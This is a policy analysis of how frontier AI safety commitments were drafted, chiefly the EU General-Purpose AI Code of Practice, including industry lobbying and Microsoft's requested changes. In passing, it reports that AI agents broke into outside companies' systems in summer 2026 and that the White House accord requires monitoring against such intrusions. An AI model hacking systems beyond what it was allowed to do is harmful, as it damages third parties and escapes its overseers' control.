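Much of the text of the Seoul commitments was already familiar to the largest companies. It opens with eight "current best practices", including internal and external red-teaming, protection of model weights, and ways for users to recognise AI-generated material. The list covers all six of the UK headings that companies had accepted in July 2023. The UK government named the US voluntary commitments as one of the agreements the Seoul text built on. Anna Makanju of OpenAI compared the safety practices that the text promotes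 to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had adopted the previous year. Signing partly meant repeating earlier promises and describing existing work for companies like OpenAI, while others had to write a safety framework for the first time.

The governments expected to keep working with companies on these questions. The day after the announcement, countries set a goal of developing proposals with AI companies, civil society and academia before the summit in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

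### What does the White House accord add?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a useful comparison because much more is known about its drafting. President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the voluntary, one-page document on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026) said it formalised industry self-regulation.

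Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, especially where cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats are concerned. It also makes sure that its models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
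3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to settle standards and best practices among themselves. The accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. It also has no penalties or timeline, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*. It does mention possible future laws or regulations, which Basu takes as leaving room for a tougher federal regime.

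*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), published a day after Trump presented the accord, reported that the idea came from a conversation involving Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. He sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner the week before. The two discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about principles that the major companies could accept, and circulated a draft before the White House meeting. Huang helped win support for it.

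The evidence for this account is fairly good. Stan reports that Gold relied on one source and that two others confirmed the story. Politico then confirmed it with five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. The sources are anonymous, some may have spoken to both outlets, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. Two of Politico's five also said Huang and administration officials helped shape the text before the meeting. The head of one signatory company therefore probably started the accord and circulated its first draft, and others probably helped write the final wording. The announcements of the UK paper and the Seoul commitments do not identify who started either draft.

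The accord also gives a second reason not to assume that companies wrote what they signed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon both attended the White House lunch, but their companies didn't sign. Anthropic signed, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development. He told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Attending the lunch, signing the accord and drafting it were separate, and the same may have been true of the Seoul commitments.

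Whether companies drafted a text is a poor guide to how strict it is. The accord drew on a company draft, yet it is stricter than the Seoul commitments on outside scrutiny. Each signatory to the accord commits to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, whereas a company can satisfy paragraph VIII of the Seoul text by explaining that it involves no outsiders. The Seoul text is stronger elsewhere. It includes commitments to set thresholds and to withhold a model that a company cannot make safe enough, and neither appears among the accord's four layers as Business Standard describes them. The accord also came after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems, which may explain why executives were ready to accept auditors in 2026.

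After the accord was signed, the administration's AI task force met the companies and set a deadline for the external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies had not accepted that date in the accord itself.

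## Who had access to the drafting of the EU Code?

About 1,000 participants could comment on drafts of the EU Code, but only developers had a regular series of workshops with the people writing it. The European Commission itself announced those workshops, but it is less certain which companies saw the final text before publication. Companies also had leverage that other participants lacked, because the Commission wanted them to sign the Code.

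### The drafting procedure

Article 56 of the AI Act made the AI Office responsible for getting the Code written and set a deadline of 2 May 2025. The Office opened a public consultation on 30 July 2024 and invited organisations and experts to apply to take part in the drafting. On 30 September, nearly 1,000 participants attended the first plenary, an online meeting for everyone involved.

The participants joined four working groups, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body. One covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to identify and assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how to reduce it through company governance.

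The chairs and vice-chairs of the groups, rather than these participants, wrote the Code. They were thirteen independent experts whom the AI Office had selected. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, collecting comments on each draft before writing the next. They missed the May deadline, and the final text came out on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect.

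Developers had an extra channel for input in nearly every drafting round, according to the late March 2025 version of the timeline in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*.

| Round | Channels for all participants | Extra channels for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first draft | Written consultation from 30 July 2024; plenary on 30 September | Workshop with the chairs on 23 October |
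| After the first draft (14 November 2024) | Working groups and plenary, 18–22 November; written comments | Probably a second round of workshops |
| After the second draft (19 December 2024) | Working groups in the week of 13 January 2025; plenary on 27 January; written comments | Workshops in the week of 20 January |
| After the third draft (11 March 2025) | Working groups in the week of 17 March; plenary on 28 March; written comments until 30 March | Workshops in the week of 24 March |
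| April to 10 July 2025 | A closing plenary to present the final text | Further consultations |

The Commission called the March workshops the fourth, so there must have been one round that its timeline doesn't date, most likely in November.

The October workshop may have mattered most, because it took place before the chairs had published anything. In *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the European Commission named two sources for the first draft, the written consultation open to everyone and the workshop with developers. The working groups discussed the draft only after it was written. If a developer talked the chairs out of an idea in October, comparing the published drafts would not reveal it.

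### Why did developers get their own workshops?

In *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the European Commission said that developers would "discuss directly with the Chairs and Vice-Chairs" in all four drafting rounds because they are the Code's main addressees. The discussions took place under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. To keep the process transparent, the AI Office promised to write high-level minutes and share them with all plenary participants.

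The AI Act gives some support for treating developers differently. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite providers and national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society, academia and others "may support the process". The AI Office should also aim for codes that "take due account of the needs and interests of all interested parties", but drafters can take account of people's interests without meeting them. MediaLaws objects that the article calls for "involvement of all interested parties", which is a stronger requirement than the one in the text.

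### What did the April 2025 investigation find?

The most detailed account of access is *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. It came out at the end of April 2025, while the chairs were still working on the final text. The two groups interviewed insiders, some of them anonymous, and analysed lobby papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU member states. The papers show what companies wanted but not whom they met, so the findings on access rest mainly on the interviews.

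According to the investigation, nearly 400 organisations took part in the process. Nearly half of the companies reportedly invited to the provider workshops were from the US. These 15 companies included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Europe's Mistral AI and SiloAI also took part. The US share is unsurprising because so many large developers are American. A list of invitations also can't show who attended or who spoke most.

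The roughly 350 other organisations could not attend these workshops. Sources also told the investigators that the AI Office never distributed the minutes it had promised. If so, civil society groups could not find out what developers had told the chairs, and so could not respond to it.

The Commission holds minutes of some workshops. In December 2025 a researcher, Mateus Carvalho, used AsktheEU, a website for document requests, to ask the Commission for documents about the drafting. The correspondence lists five sets of workshop minutes. This doesn't show whether participants received them at the time. The Commission also asked Carvalho to narrow his request to 15 documents, which he considered too few for his research.

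Each working group had about 300 members, who submitted questions through an online tool called Slido and voted on one another's. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular, though sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights organisation, said there was no chat function and participants could respond to speakers only with emojis. According to MediaLaws, up to ten people, chosen beforehand, could speak at each meeting.

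Everyone could send written comments, but that took staff time. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that deadlines were short and that the third draft arrived without notice after a delay of nearly a month. This was hard on civil society groups, which often had only one or two people following the process. The European Writers' Council objected to a "rushed procedure" in a private complaint to the EU's technology commissioner. The documents listed in Carvalho's correspondence include 354 general feedback forms on the first draft, 229 on the second and 158 on the third. The decline is consistent with the complaint that smaller organisations were worn out, but companies filled in these forms too, and some participants may have had less to object to in later drafts.

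Civil society groups asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft. By then, van der Geest said, officials "told us there would only be minor changes possible". MediaLaws, however, reports that civil society received no such invitation. Van der Geest's account is more reliable on this point because her organisation took part in the process and she describes what officials told participants.

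Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, was less critical of the arrangement than some others the investigators interviewed. He said it could be seen as a compromise in which the Commission gave developers direct access but also included civil society, which the AI Act did not require.

The Commission had not replied to the investigators by the time they published. A spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, later told Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement of October 2024, which offered developers workshops in addition to the working groups. Regnier could reasonably have argued that this extra channel was justified.

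### Were developers outnumbered?

Google, by contrast, complained at a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders", according to Corporate Europe Observatory. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an early 2025 lobby paper in the German parliament's lobby register, similarly describes the working groups as "led by members of civil society". The AI Office had in fact appointed independent experts to chair them.

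Google was right about the numbers. If 15 companies were nearly half of those invited to the provider workshops, a little over 30 were invited in total, so other organisations outnumbered developers by about ten to one. But the chairs decided what went into the text, and participants did not vote on it, so being able to explain a position to the chairs in a small meeting probably mattered more than having many allies in a plenary.

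Organisations could also make their views heard in writing, outside the workshops. Partnership on AI reported in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* that the final Code reflected most of the group's written recommendations. The group is a non-profit, not a developer, but technology companies helped to found it, so its success is weak evidence of how rights groups or authors fared.

Politicians had their own access to the drafting. The chairs briefed the AI Board, which represents member states. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, told Fortune that he and other former negotiators had met AI Office experts in March 2025 to object to the third draft. After the meeting, he was optimistic that the chairs would reverse the changes that worried him.

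### The consultants' ties to developers

The AI Office hired outside help to run the process. The contract went to Wavestone, a French consultancy; Intellera, an Italian one; and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. All three had ties to companies that the Code would cover, according to Corporate Europe Observatory:

- Wavestone had worked with Microsoft since 2023 to introduce its Copilot AI assistant in French companies, and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. It also worked with Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business.
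- Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, called itself "a key partner" to technology providers including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
- CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

How much these ties matter depends on what the consultants did. Insiders said the consultants mostly handled communications, managed relations with participants and prepared meetings, which gave them little say over the text. But insiders also said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Someone who condenses hundreds of submissions can affect which objections the chairs notice, even unintentionally. None of the interviews showed that a consultant had slanted a summary.

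Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that ties to a developer are not automatically a conflict of interest and that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring. He considered the arrangement legal but possibly problematic from a democratic point of view. He said it would help to know whether the consultants had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked them. Wavestone declined to say which tasks it had performed, and the other two consultants did not respond.

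In June 2025 the two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They argued that the Commission should have rejected consultancies with a commercial interest in the rules, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025). *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* (The Brussels Times) later listed three ongoing Ombudsman inquiries into AI, none of which concerned the consultants.

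### Who saw the final text first?

On 30 June 2025, ten days before the Code was published, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) made the more serious charge that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". Paul Nemitz had retired from a senior post at the Commission that year, and Amin Oueslati worked on European AI policy at The Future Society. They may well have had good sources, but they didn't name any or identify the companies.

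Other sources support part of the charge. *AI model providers invited to key meeting on EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) had reported three days earlier that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were due to see the final version at a meeting on 2 July. MediaLaws also mentions consultations with providers between the third draft and the final one. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that, after publication, a group of members of the European Parliament asked why the Commission had not consulted Parliament on significant late changes when "most providers reportedly received the full text".

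These accounts make it likely that developers saw the final text before Parliament and the other participants did. They don't confirm that only US companies saw it early, because "most providers" is a wider group that may have included European developers such as Mistral AI. The lawmakers also wrote "reportedly", which suggests they were relying on other people's accounts.

Gardhouse and colleagues later described the Code as shaped "to a significant extent by industry participation". Their paper adds little independent support, because Oueslati co-wrote it and it cites his article with Nemitz.

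The date companies received the text matters more than the fact that they received it early. A company that first saw it on 2 July had eight days before publication, enough to ask for a few changes but not to renegotiate the Code. A company that had a version in June could have objected while the chairs were still revising. *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 9 July that lawmakers had complained of last-minute changes, but their complaint doesn't show who asked for the changes.

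The Commission does not appear to have answered this charge directly. Regnier's denial of favouritism came two months earlier and concerned the workshops. The day after the code's publication, Meta and Google said they wanted to study the contents in detail before deciding whether to sign, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. This would be surprising if they had already had the text for weeks, although a company may also say this to buy time.

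### Why did signatures give companies leverage?

A voluntary code that no large developer signs would look like a failure, however good its content. Companies and the other participants knew this. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources" if developers stayed out, and expected the drafters to concede enough to get companies to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati similarly argued that some in the EU had turned the signatures of large technology companies into the "currency of the Code's success".

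Rights organisations could also walk out of the drafting, as Reporters Without Borders did. Its departure may have embarrassed the Commission, but the Code could still work without the organisation. Other groups stayed because they feared the text would get weaker if they left.

Companies pressed for changes in public. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign the Code without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would take part. About a week later, at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The timing suggests she was responding to the companies, but the Commission had already made deregulation a priority.

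Accounts differ on when Meta refused to sign the Code. Nemitz and Oueslati date the refusal to February 2025, months before there was a final text, while Agence Europe reported in July that Meta was still undecided. Meta publicly refused on 18 July. The February statement was therefore probably a threat to refuse if Meta disliked the outcome of the drafting. Such a threat gives a company more bargaining power than a firm refusal, because it can still offer to sign.

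Most of the other large developers, including Google, signed all or part of the Code. Google's signature alone doesn't show whether the Commission conceded enough to win it over or Google had intended to sign all along.

Benifei urged companies to follow the Code because they had "obtained important concessions". Industry groups did not think the concessions went far enough. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), a statement by a technology trade association, called the final Code a disproportionate burden on providers. Such complaints are weak evidence of how much companies obtained, since an association has reason to keep asking for more after a partial win. Nemitz and Oueslati call this habit "complain, then comply", and recall that Google once claimed it could not handle requests under the right to be forgotten, which it now processes in large numbers.

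The Commission was also under time pressure. Some member states and companies wanted to pause parts of the law if the guidance was not ready when the duties took effect. *AI developers see final iteration of EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that, on the day the Code came out, the Commission was informally discussing a grace period to ease early compliance. A grace period would make signing less burdensome without changing the Code's text.

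### Pressure from the US government

The Trump administration opposed EU technology rules throughout the later drafting rounds. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris against "tightening the screws on U.S. tech companies", and the administration threatened tariffs against governments that tax or fine such companies. In late April Bloomberg reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission, calling the Code excessively burdensome and urging a pause in applying the AI Act. The Commission confirmed receiving the letter.

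If this letter was sent in April, it could have affected the final text but not the third draft, which appeared on 11 March. Vance's speech and the tariff threat came early enough to have influenced both. Benifei thought US pressure might have contributed to the weaker third draft, but considered it naive to expect concessions to satisfy the administration.

This pressure is hard to separate from the companies' own. Corporate Europe Observatory accuses large technology companies of using the US government against EU rules, but the letter alone doesn't show that any company asked for it. Nemitz and Oueslati describe the reverse effect, in which US companies could refuse to sign to show support for their government. A Commission official worried about tariffs then had a reason unrelated to AI safety to want American companies to sign.

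### The law also binds companies that refuse

Companies that refused to sign the Code still had to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission stated in its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) that providers could demonstrate compliance in another adequate way. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that a company doing so would have to show that its own methods met the Act's requirements equally well. Meta therefore still has to assess and reduce systemic risks if it places a model with such risks on the EU market.

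The Commission also had alternatives to collecting signatures. Under Article 56, it can approve a code by an implementing act, a binding measure that gives the code general validity across the EU. If the chairs had failed to finish by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office had found the Code inadequate, the Commission could have issued common rules itself. Nemitz and Oueslati urged the Commission to use its leverage, arguing that it could adopt a stricter version without the companies' consent.

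These powers made a refusal less damaging than companies' threats implied, but using them would have taken time and political will. An implementing act must go through a procedure involving the member states, some of which wanted to delay parts of the law. When companies were deciding whether to sign, the Commission was also a year away from being able to enforce the duties. In early 2026 it was still undecided whether there would be an implementing act. A member of the European Parliament had asked the Commission to adopt one, and the European Ombudsman asked how the Commission would decide (*Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

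## Which company requests entered the EU Code's text?

Microsoft asked for nine changes to the safety rules in the third draft of the EU Code. The final text includes three of them in full and three in part, and omits the other three. Two of the omitted requests, to make external evaluation optional and to remove harmful manipulation from the list of risks every provider must assess, were probably the most important to safety. The drafters have not explained most of the changes they made in the last round, so the matches are consistent with influence but don't prove it.

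The requests come from *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a five-page paper that Microsoft sent to the German economics ministry on 8 April 2025. The paper is public through the German parliament's lobby register. Microsoft gives the numbers of most of the measures it wants changed and proposes an amendment for each request, so readers can check the requests against the drafts from before and after the paper.

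The earlier draft is the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (11 March 2025), by the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues. Nine of them, including Samwald and Bengio, signed the safety chapter of the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (10 July 2025). In the table, "refused" means only that the rule stayed, whatever the reason.

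| Provision | Microsoft's request | Third draft | Final text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation before release | Make it optional | Required, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or the provider finds no qualified assessor | Required, with much the same two exceptions | Refused |
| Harmful manipulation | Take it off the mandatory risk list | One of four mandatory risks | One of four mandatory risks | Refused |
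| Model behaviour inside products | Treat it as optional context | Evaluations take foreseeable products into account | Evaluations match the expected use, including planned products | Refused |
| Near misses | Make reporting voluntary | Incident reports include any known similar near misses | Incident reports include connected patterns, such as near-miss data | Partly met |
| Monitoring after release | Don't prescribe techniques | Providers must track breaches of use restrictions and monitor their own products | Tracking breaches is one of 11 example methods; monitoring their own products stays | Partly met |
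| Length and overlap | Merge overlapping commitments | 16 commitments | 10 commitments, some still separate that Microsoft wanted merged | Partly met |
| Early assessment of each model | Drop it | Due four weeks after the provider notifies the AI Office | Gone, with parts moved to other documents | Met |
| Qualifications of evaluation teams | Make them optional | Several members must each meet one of three criteria | Similar criteria, labelled "indicative" | Met |
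| Languages | Test only those the provider claims to support | Best efforts to cover all major European languages | No clause on languages | Met |

### Why did external evaluation stay in?

Microsoft based its main argument on the AI Act, which requires providers to evaluate their models but doesn't prescribe a method. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions both internal and external testing, and Microsoft read it as letting providers choose between them "as appropriate". The company also objected that few outside experts can assess these risks, and that there is not yet an agreed way to tell whether an external test is valid.

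Microsoft proposed that the Code merely encourage external assessment before release, and only when the model poses risks beyond those of existing models, the provider lacks the expertise to assess them, and qualified assessors are available.

Microsoft's legal point has some force. The Decoder, a technology news site, also pointed out when the first draft appeared that the Act did not yet provide for external audits of this kind. But the chairs cited the same recital as part of the legal basis for requiring such audits. "As appropriate" could mean that the provider decides, or that the answer depends on how dangerous the model is. The chairs' definition of "appropriate" in the final Code, "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", fits the second reading better, although it applies only to the Code and not to the Act.

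In a statement on the safety chapter, the European Union's appointed chairs and vice-chairs also responded more generally to complaints that they had gone beyond the law. They called the Code "a voluntary tool" and said the chapter specifies one way to comply. A provider convinced that internal testing satisfies the Act can decline to sign and make that case to the AI Office.

Under the final text, a provider can skip external evaluation in two situations:

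1. **The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.** The reference can be a model that has been through the full risk assessment, or one that was on the market before the Code came out. The provider must know enough about it and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must not create a materially different risk scenario or score higher on relevant benchmarks, although the provider may disregard small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
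2. **The provider cannot appoint a qualified evaluator.** It must have searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

A provider that uses either exception has to justify this in its report to the AI Office, though the public might not see the justification. The first exception should apply more often to minor updates and cheaper versions than to a flagship model that outperforms everything before it. The second is easier to abuse because the provider judges who is qualified. Samwald and colleagues require "significant domain expertise" without defining it, so a provider could set a standard that nobody meets.

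Both exceptions predate Microsoft's April paper. The chairs suggested in the second draft that a model similar to an existing one might not need external assessment, and the third draft contained both exceptions. In their notes on that draft, Oliver and colleagues said they kept hearing that there were too few capable evaluators, so they delayed the requirement until November 2025. Some participants also worried about evaluators who would not protect trade secrets. The chairs made clear that a provider could reject such evaluators, even if that left it with none. The notes attribute these concerns to "stakeholders", without naming companies.

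The last round made the clause stricter in some ways and looser in others. The chairs removed the delay and lengthened the suggested public call from two weeks to 20 business days. But they also narrowed the evaluators' job from assessing systemic risk to running model evaluations, and allowed a "similarly safe" model to have small capability gains, which the third draft had ruled out.

Microsoft had also asked for less emphasis on "white-box" and "grey-box" access, which let evaluators see all or some of a model's internal workings. The final text omits both terms, but under it evaluators should still get internal data "as appropriate", including the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). They should also get the model version with the fewest safeguards.

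### What happened to the other requests?

Microsoft argued that the risk of harmful manipulation depends mostly on the product built around a model, so a provider can hardly measure it in the model alone. It added that Article 5 of the AI Act already bans manipulative techniques. The chairs kept manipulation on the mandatory list but rewrote the definition. In the third draft, the risk existed unless a provider could rule out, "without reasonable doubt", that a system built on its model could use the banned techniques. The final definition drops this test and covers efforts to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

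The deleted test was the part most open to Microsoft's objection, since it concerned products. It was also very hard to pass, because almost any capable language model can write deceptive text, and the chairs could have dropped it for that reason alone.

A near miss is a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. Suppose a model helps someone plan an attack on a hospital's network but a filter blocks the last step, and a month later another user succeeds. Under the third draft, the provider's report on the successful attack would have to mention the earlier attempt if the provider knew of it. Under the final text, the report should cover patterns that the provider can reasonably connect to the incident, and near-miss data is mentioned only as an example. This gives the provider more discretion, but less than Microsoft wanted.

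The chairs gave near misses a larger role elsewhere in the Code. The third draft listed only serious incidents as grounds for reviewing a company's safety framework or updating its report on a model, but under the final text a near miss can also be grounds for either. Microsoft also wanted reporting limited to confirmed incidents. The chairs instead extended the duty to cases where a provider suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused a cybersecurity breach or disrupted critical infrastructure.

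Microsoft's clearest success was on the early assessment of individual models. The third draft gave providers four weeks after notifying the AI Office of a model to send an assessment with forecasts of the model's capabilities, planned tests and safeguards, and any risks that might arise during development. If those risks were significant, the provider might have to update the assessment before release. Microsoft objected that the four weeks would usually end before training did, so the assessment would be incomplete and misleading. It suggested deleting the measure and moving the useful parts into the safety framework and the later model report.

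The final text largely follows that suggestion. Providers now have to state in the framework when they expect their models to pass the highest risk tier reached so far, and put the test results in the model report. A provider can send that report to the AI Office up to 15 business days after release if it sends an interim version and the Office considers that the provider is acting in good faith.

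Some dangers arise before release, such as theft of the model or its use to speed up AI research inside the company. An assessment written during training would have been more useful against those dangers than a complete report at launch, even though Microsoft was right that it would leave out a lot.

This change was already likely before Microsoft wrote its paper. In March, Oliver and colleagues said they expected to streamline these assessments further, and reported that "many stakeholders, in particular providers" had objected to the paperwork in the second draft.

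The change to team qualifications probably matters less. The third draft required several members of each evaluation team to have relevant research or engineering experience, to have designed a recognised evaluation, or to have worked in the field for three years. Microsoft objected that nobody had shown such credentials predict good evaluations, and that in large companies one team may design a test while another runs it. The final text keeps a similar list as a guide and still requires teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Large developers could probably have met the old criteria easily.

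Microsoft asked the chairs to narrow the clause on language testing, but they removed it. Even under Microsoft's amendment, a provider that advertises its model in Polish would have had to make an effort to test it in Polish. The final text doesn't mention languages, though it requires evaluations to match the model's expected use, which arguably covers Polish. Safeguards that work in English can fail in other languages, so the omission could matter. Because the chairs went further than Microsoft asked, the removal is weak evidence of the company's influence.

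### What happened to discrimination?

The second draft treated large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk that every provider had to assess. Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask for it to be downgraded, according to confidential lobby papers obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The third draft removed it from the mandatory list.

There, "risk to non-discrimination" appeared among "other types of risks for potential consideration". A provider had to assess such a risk only if it was specific to the most advanced capabilities and the provider could reasonably foresee that its model posed it. Oliver and colleagues said they shortened the mandatory list to focus it on risks specific to those capabilities, and because they thought other laws dealt better with some of the serious risks they had removed. They mentioned the AI Act's rules for AI systems,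 the EU's data protection regulation, and its laws on digital services and markets.

The first reason has a basis in the Act's definition of systemic risk, since discrimination isn't limited to the most advanced models. A simple program that ranks job applicants can discriminate against older people, and a more capable model doesn't necessarily discriminate more.

But the same definition in the Act expressly mentions negative effects on fundamental rights. Microsoft also made both arguments, about capabilities and about other laws, against listing harmful manipulation, and the chairs kept that risk on the list. So the legal argument doesn't fully explain why discrimination came off the list. One possible difference is that manipulation fits the Act's definition better, since persuasion plausibly improves as models become more capable.

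The final text still leaves discrimination off the mandatory list, but gives it somewhat more weight than the third draft did. Providers must now compile a list of risks that could be systemic, and "will draw upon" a set of examples that includes non-discrimination. They then analyse each risk and decide whether it is systemic.

Under the second draft's approach, a developer whose model helps thousands of European employers sort job applications, for example, would always have had to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. Under the third draft, it might never have seriously considered that risk. Under the final text, it should consider non-discrimination when compiling its list of risks, but can stop there if it concludes that the bias is not specific to advanced capabilities. In its report to the AI Office, it must describe how it identified the risks, and the Office could challenge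 its conclusion.

The companies therefore got most of what they wanted in the third draft in March and kept most of it in the final text in July. The final text reversed some of the third draft's concessions after former parliamentary negotiators, including Brando Benifei, objected to them, but it contains no explanation linking the reversals to those objections.

The identical wording suggests that Google and Microsoft coordinated or worked from a common source, such as a trade association's paper. It doesn't show whether the chairs followed them, which depends partly on who else asked for the change in the 336 responses to the second draft.

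### Why did the performance indicators disappear?

The second draft attached key performance indicators (KPIs) to many of its measures, meant to show whether a provider was doing what it had promised. One counted the engineering hours spent drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing, and another set a percentage for exploratory research. The chairs removed all of them in the third draft and told participants not to expect any in the final Code, which has none.

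Their usual explanation was that the indicators were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could hit the target without achieving the target's purpose. For example, a company could log hundreds of hours of poor testing while a skilled team finds the same dangerous capability in a week. Oliver and colleagues also thought the hours target did not suit the size and structure of many providers. Some participants had also read the company governance indicators as compulsory, which the chairs had not intended.

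The change to the hours target looks more like a correction than a concession. The final text requires providers to use state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's capabilities, and at least to match the skill of the people likely to misuse it. This requirement keeps the target's aim and is harder to meet by spending hours unproductively, although checking compliance takes an expert.

The case for dropping the research percentage is weaker, because the chairs later dropped the underlying research duty too. The third draft still required providers to do exploratory research on better ways to assess or reduce risks. The final text requires them to include open-ended testing of the model itself, but its introductory recitals only encourage research on new methods.

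The final text still has numbers that outsiders with access to the documents can check. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations and require at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. But the indicators would have made it easier to compare two companies that both claim to do enough.

Microsoft's April paper came too late to affect this decision, and the chairs don't say in their notes who asked for it. In December 2024 they had warned readers of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that "significant updates will likely occur". Some of the indicators may have been experiments that the chairs would have dropped without any lobbying.

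### What did lawmakers protest about in July 2025?

Just before the Code came out, members of the European Parliament protested that late changes had cut public transparency and weakened the rules on risk assessment. The published drafts support the first complaint and partly support the second.

The drafters narrowed the duty to publish twice. The second draft required providers to publish redacted safety frameworks and model reports, or equivalent documents. The third required this only where publication was necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The final text keeps that condition, requires only summaries, and exempts models similarly safe to, or safer than, earlier ones.

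The summaries can also leave out more. Under the third draft, a published report would summarise why the company had decided to release the model. The final text requires only high-level descriptions of the assessment results and safeguards. Companies could previously withhold sensitive commercial information only if the harm from revealing it was disproportionate to the benefit to society, but they can now remove it without weighing that benefit.

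The chairs said they made the first of these cuts "to better align with the AI Act". That may be true, but they kept external evaluation, which the Act doesn't clearly require either. They also acknowledged that publishing such documents was "already a common practice in the industry". The third draft therefore required companies to publish less than many of them already did.

Several duties on risk assessment also became weaker between March and July:

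- Providers had to express risk estimates in numbers where possible and appropriate. They can now use purely qualitative estimates, such as "moderate" or "critical".
- Larger providers had to share evaluation tools and good practices with others. The final text only recognises the advantages of sharing.
- External assessors had to assess systemic risks more broadly, where they now only evaluate models.

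The protection for whistleblowers weakened too. The third draft committed providers not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities, while the final text lists not retaliating as one example of a healthy risk culture. EU whistleblower law still applies.

The lawmakers were right that important duties had gone, but other rules became stricter over the same months. The third draft had no fixed schedule for updating model reports. Under the final text, a provider must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. It must also keep records of serious incidents for five years instead of three.

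The chairs published no draft between March and July, so the comparison can't show which cuts came late in that period. It also doesn't clearly link the cuts to Microsoft, whose April paper did not ask for weaker rules on publication, numerical estimates, sharing tools or retaliation. Microsoft may have asked for those changes elsewhere, or other companies may have. The chairs may also have made some of them just to shorten the text.

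### Did the industry get what it wanted?

Industry groups welcomed the direction of the changes but wanted more. Bitkom (2025), a German digital industry association, said on the day of publication that the Code was simpler than the early drafts and closer to the wording of the law. Bitkom still wanted much less bureaucracy and changes to testing duties that it considered very extensive but vague. The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025), whose members include Microsoft, praised the added flexibility, better protection of trade secrets and "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act". That alignment was the main theme of Microsoft's paper.

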